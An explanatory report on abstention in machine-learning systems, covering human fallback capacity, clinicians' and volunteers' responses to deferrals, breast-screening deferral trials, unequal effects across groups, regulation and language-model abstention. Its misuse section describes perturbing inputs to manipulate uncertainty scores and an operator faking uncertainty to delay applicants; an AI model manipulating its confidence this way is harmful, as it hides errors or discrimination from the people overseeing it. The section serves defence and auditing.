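The table also shows how much spare capacity the fallback needs. A dirty lens or a change of supplier could raise the share of unfamiliar inputs from 1% to 50% within a day. At three minutes per case, reviewing the abstentions from 10,000 daily inputs would then take more than 210 hours instead of 29. Unless the hospital has planned for this, most cases must wait, or someone will be tempted to loosen the threshold when the model is least reliable.

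### Who takes over

A clinician who receives an abstention can usually take another look, order a test or ask a colleague. But if a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, a car travelling at 100 km/h goes about 140 metres before anyone takes over. The car therefore needs an automatic fallback, such as slowing down or stopping at the roadside.

If a self-driving car's model abstains on a motorway, stopping the car may be riskier than relying on a doubtful prediction. In Chow's rule, the threshold for abstaining depends on the loss from rejecting an input. That loss is much larger in fast traffic than in a car park, so a single fixed threshold would be wrong in at least one of them.

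The rate of false alarms also matters more. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would trigger 1.5 abstentions a second under a rule that rejects 5% of familiar inputs. The car would have to combine the scores of many pictures before acting, but consecutive pictures are so similar that a mistake on one is likely to recur on the next. The score also has to arrive in time, which is difficult for full linearization when it takes 25 times as long as a plain run.

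Engineers can also use the variance before the machine starts moving. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, do this for robots trained in simulation. They train several networks to predict the robot's future reward and measure how much the predictions vary on a small set of data from the place where the robot will work. If the variance is above a threshold, they train the robot under a wider range of simulated conditions and test again. They deploy it only once the variance is low enough.

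Danesh and colleagues tested this method in simulation and on a four-legged robot. It avoids a sudden handover but needs data from the new setting in advance. It also makes one decision for the whole setting, so it does not protect against a single strange input after deployment. A deployed robot would need a separate check for such inputs.

### How people respond to an abstention

Researchers often estimate a combined system's accuracy by pooling the model's answers on accepted inputs with answers that people gave earlier, without AI, on the rejected ones. This assumes that people answer the same way when they know a model has abstained. Two experiments tested that assumption.

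Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's prediction was right on exactly half. Some people were shown the prediction, some were told that the model had deferred, some received both messages, and some received neither.

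People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Showing the prediction generally made people less accurate. When people saw a wrong prediction without the deferral message, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

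Seeing a correct prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Wrong predictions seem to have had the larger effect because the model tended to make mistakes on the photographs that people also found difficult. Without seeing a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model classified correctly and on only 50.5% of the others. They therefore had less to gain when the model was right and were easier to mislead when it was wrong.

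This overlap also affects estimates of the fallback's accuracy. In the historical data, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time on a mixture of easy and hard photographs. That figure is not directly comparable with the experiment's results, because the experiment had different participants and the researchers balanced the difficult photographs by class. Even so, an engineer who assumed 96% accuracy on rejected inputs would probably be far too optimistic.

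Clinicians responded less favourably in a later experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to choose treatments. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these, and each condition had its own treatment. The AI predicted each condition separately, so it could abstain on one and still show its predictions for the other two.

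Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of wrong predictions. The researchers also withheld some correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld, to make the abstention rule imperfect. The table gives the results for the conditions on which the AI would have abstained.

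| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstaining removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians who received an abstention missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than clinicians working alone. Jabbour and colleagues consider a missed treatment potentially more harmful than an unneeded one in this illness.

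Clinicians may have taken the abstention to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not. They may also have focused on the conditions that still showed a prediction. In an exploratory analysis, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians.

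The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or case order may explain part of the difference between working with AI and working alone. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because assignment was random. The abstention rule in this study used the true diagnoses, which no deployed system has. With propagated variance, or any other score that can be computed without the diagnoses, clinicians would still see some of the wrong predictions.

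### Deferral in breast cancer screening

Most large studies of deferral have been in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, but fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened has cancer, so a system that could reliably identify normal images would save a lot of work.

Google DeepMind (2023) describes an early system, CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to use an AI's prediction and when to defer to clinicians. In simulations on a large set of stored UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual double reading, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. No clinician responded to an actual deferral in these simulations.

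A Dutch study comes closer to the threshold rules in this report. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Verboom and colleagues compared several uncertainty scores on 41,469 stored examinations. They chose the thresholds using examinations from half the women and tested them on those from the other half. The best score was the entropy of the estimated probability of cancer in the most suspicious region.

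With this score, the AI decided 38% of the examinations alone and left the rest to two radiologists. The combination found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for standard double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations it was certain about and 0.87 on the others, so the score identified the harder images. This was also a simulation, and it assumed that radiologists would read the deferred images as they had before.

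*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women in routine screening in Germany. The AI tagged the least suspicious images as normal and displayed a warning if a radiologist saw nothing wrong in one of the most suspicious images. It abstained on the images in between. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

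The evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. They used it more often for images tagged as normal, so the detection rates had to be adjusted. Before adjustment, the rates were closer together, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

Radiologists read every image in this study, including the ones tagged as normal, so we can estimate how often the tag was wrong. They found 45 cancers in 262,055 tagged examinations, or 1.7 per 10,000, compared with about 142 per 10,000 in the others. The true error rate is higher, because this count leaves out cancers the radiologists also missed. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations when at least one of them used the AI, and 2.3 when neither did. The tag may have made them less careful, but these rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers.

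Two trials since then provide stronger evidence. Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) summarizes a Spanish trial that applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. Under one strategy, no radiologist read the images that the AI rated as low risk, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. This reduced the workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also increased recalls by 14.8%, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance.

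The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to a system in which an AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives the results for 105,915 women. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* calls this a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore supports the claim that the AI strategy is not much worse than standard reading, but it is weak evidence that the strategy prevents interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of all cancers with AI, compared with 73.8% without.

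These studies show that deferral can work on ordinary mammograms. Most of the systems divided images by estimated cancer risk, not by how unfamiliar they were, and none used propagated variance. The results do not show how the systems would handle an unfamiliar scanner or a faulty image.

### Unequal effects between groups

Abstaining can lower the average error rate while helping some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets in which a misleading feature usually appears with the correct label. One contains chest X-rays of patients who may have fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

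On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, abstaining more often lowered the worst group's accuracy. Jones and colleagues found similar results with Monte Carlo dropout instead of softmax, so replacing softmax with a score based on repeated sampling does not remove the problem.

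To see why this happens, give each prediction a signed confidence that is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold τ removes every prediction between −τ and τ. Suppose that the signed confidence is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in both of two groups, with a mean of 1 in group A and −0.25 in group B:

| | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy with τ = 1 | Coverage with τ = 1 |
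|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Group B | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In group B, the model is wrong more often than right, and its most confident predictions are the least accurate. Raising the threshold removes more of its right answers than its wrong ones. More generally, Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric distributions whose tails meet a certain condition, the effect of abstaining depends on whether the group's accuracy starts above or below 50%.

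They also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spreads them over the groups without regard to membership. The real classifiers did worse on the worst-performing group. They did much better after training that aims for equal accuracy across groups, and abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. However, this training requires knowing each training example's group.

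Later work builds fairness into the abstention rule. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a training loss that accounts for performance in different groups, a similar method for regression, and a theoretical analysis of abstention under a fairness constraint. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups, which can hide differences between smaller ones. It proposes abstaining when the data contain enough evidence against both possible answers for a subgroup, rather than when the model's confidence is low, so a subgroup would not lose predictions merely because it is small.

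A system can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. In the Dutch study, the AI's predictions were more often uncertain for younger women with dense breasts. Those women would receive the usual double reading, so they would lose little. But a loan applicant for whom the system abstains may have to wait longer and depend on one loan officer's judgment.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine abstention under UK law. A bank might have less data on some groups, so its model would abstain on them more often. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even if the threshold is the same for everyone. They consider it legally safer to show the uncertain prediction with a warning, which they call selective friction, but they say its effect on decision quality is unknown.

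The experiment with wildlife photographs suggests that this could make decisions worse. The averages that Bondi and colleagues report imply that people were about 59% accurate when they saw both the prediction and the deferral message, compared with 61.9% when they saw only the deferral message. Classifying animal photographs is very different from assessing loan applications, but the legally safer design may be less accurate there too.

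### Manipulation and misuse

Attackers usually try to change a network's predicted class, but if the network can abstain, changing its uncertainty score may be enough. A small change to the input can lower the score of a wrong prediction so that the system accepts it, or raise the score of a correct one so that the system rejects it. Because the predicted class stays the same, a test that measures only accuracy would not reveal the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers in 2021.

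Propagated variance has no special protection against attack, since under linearization it can jump when a single ReLU unit switches on or off. An attacker could also target the fallback to human review by making the system reject more familiar inputs. In the example with 1% unfamiliar inputs, raising the rejection rate for familiar inputs from 5% to 20% would add 1,485 cases to the reviewers' queue and make genuine problems harder to find.

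The operator can misuse abstention too. A lender could train a model to be artificially uncertain about applicants from one neighbourhood, then cite the model's abstentions as grounds to refuse or delay their applications. The model's predictions would remain accurate, so the discrimination would look like ordinary caution. Rabanser and colleagues described this danger in 2025 and proposed that an auditor compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference dataset, where artificial uncertainty shows up as confidence far below accuracy. A cryptographic proof lets the auditor verify that the reported confidence comes from the model actually in use, without seeing its weights. The check can work only if the reference data include enough people like those the operator targeted.

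Training with propagated variance gives some protection against attacks on the predicted class. In an MNIST test by Petersen and colleagues, it gave 85% accuracy under attack, against 14% with ordinary training. A common objection to such results is that the attack may have failed only because it had no gradient to follow, so Petersen and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the gradient was zero for any pixel. They also tried attacks based on two different losses and reported the more damaging one.

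The result is only an average over three runs on a simple dataset, and the corresponding plots for CIFAR-10 leave out the version with full covariances. Petersen and colleagues say their method is less robust than adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. They attacked only the predicted class, so their test does not show whether an attacker could control when the network abstains by manipulating the variance.

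### Rules and guidance

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to abstention, although the Act does not require high-risk systems to abstain. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The results of Jabbour and colleagues suggest that overseers should also learn what a missing output means.

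Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and it requires measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. An input designed to manipulate the uncertainty score would plausibly count, since it can make the system accept a wrong prediction.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set these requirements to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

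The Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate and to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. Such monitoring is closer to novelty rejection than to a threshold on the model's own confidence. A range check can cover altitude or brightness, but developers also need a way to recognize unfamiliar content in camera images.

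Guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalized in December 2024 lets a manufacturer describe, in its original application, the changes it plans to make to a medical device after approval and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Resetting an out-of-date threshold, as Kelly and colleagues had to do, seems well suited to such a plan. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends testing a device's performance in relevant subgroups and monitoring it in use. For a device that abstains, this should include measuring each subgroup's coverage as well as its error rate.

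### Abstention in language models

A language model can abstain in words, by saying that it doesn't know or that a question has no answer. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests this with 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline, at least in part. Some have no known answer, some leave out necessary information, and others rest on a false premise.

Across the 20 models tested, larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields it was designed for. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

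How developers score answers may contribute to the problem. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, so the model should answer only when p is above 0.75. This is Chow's rule again, and it still requires a good estimate of p on questions unlike those in training.
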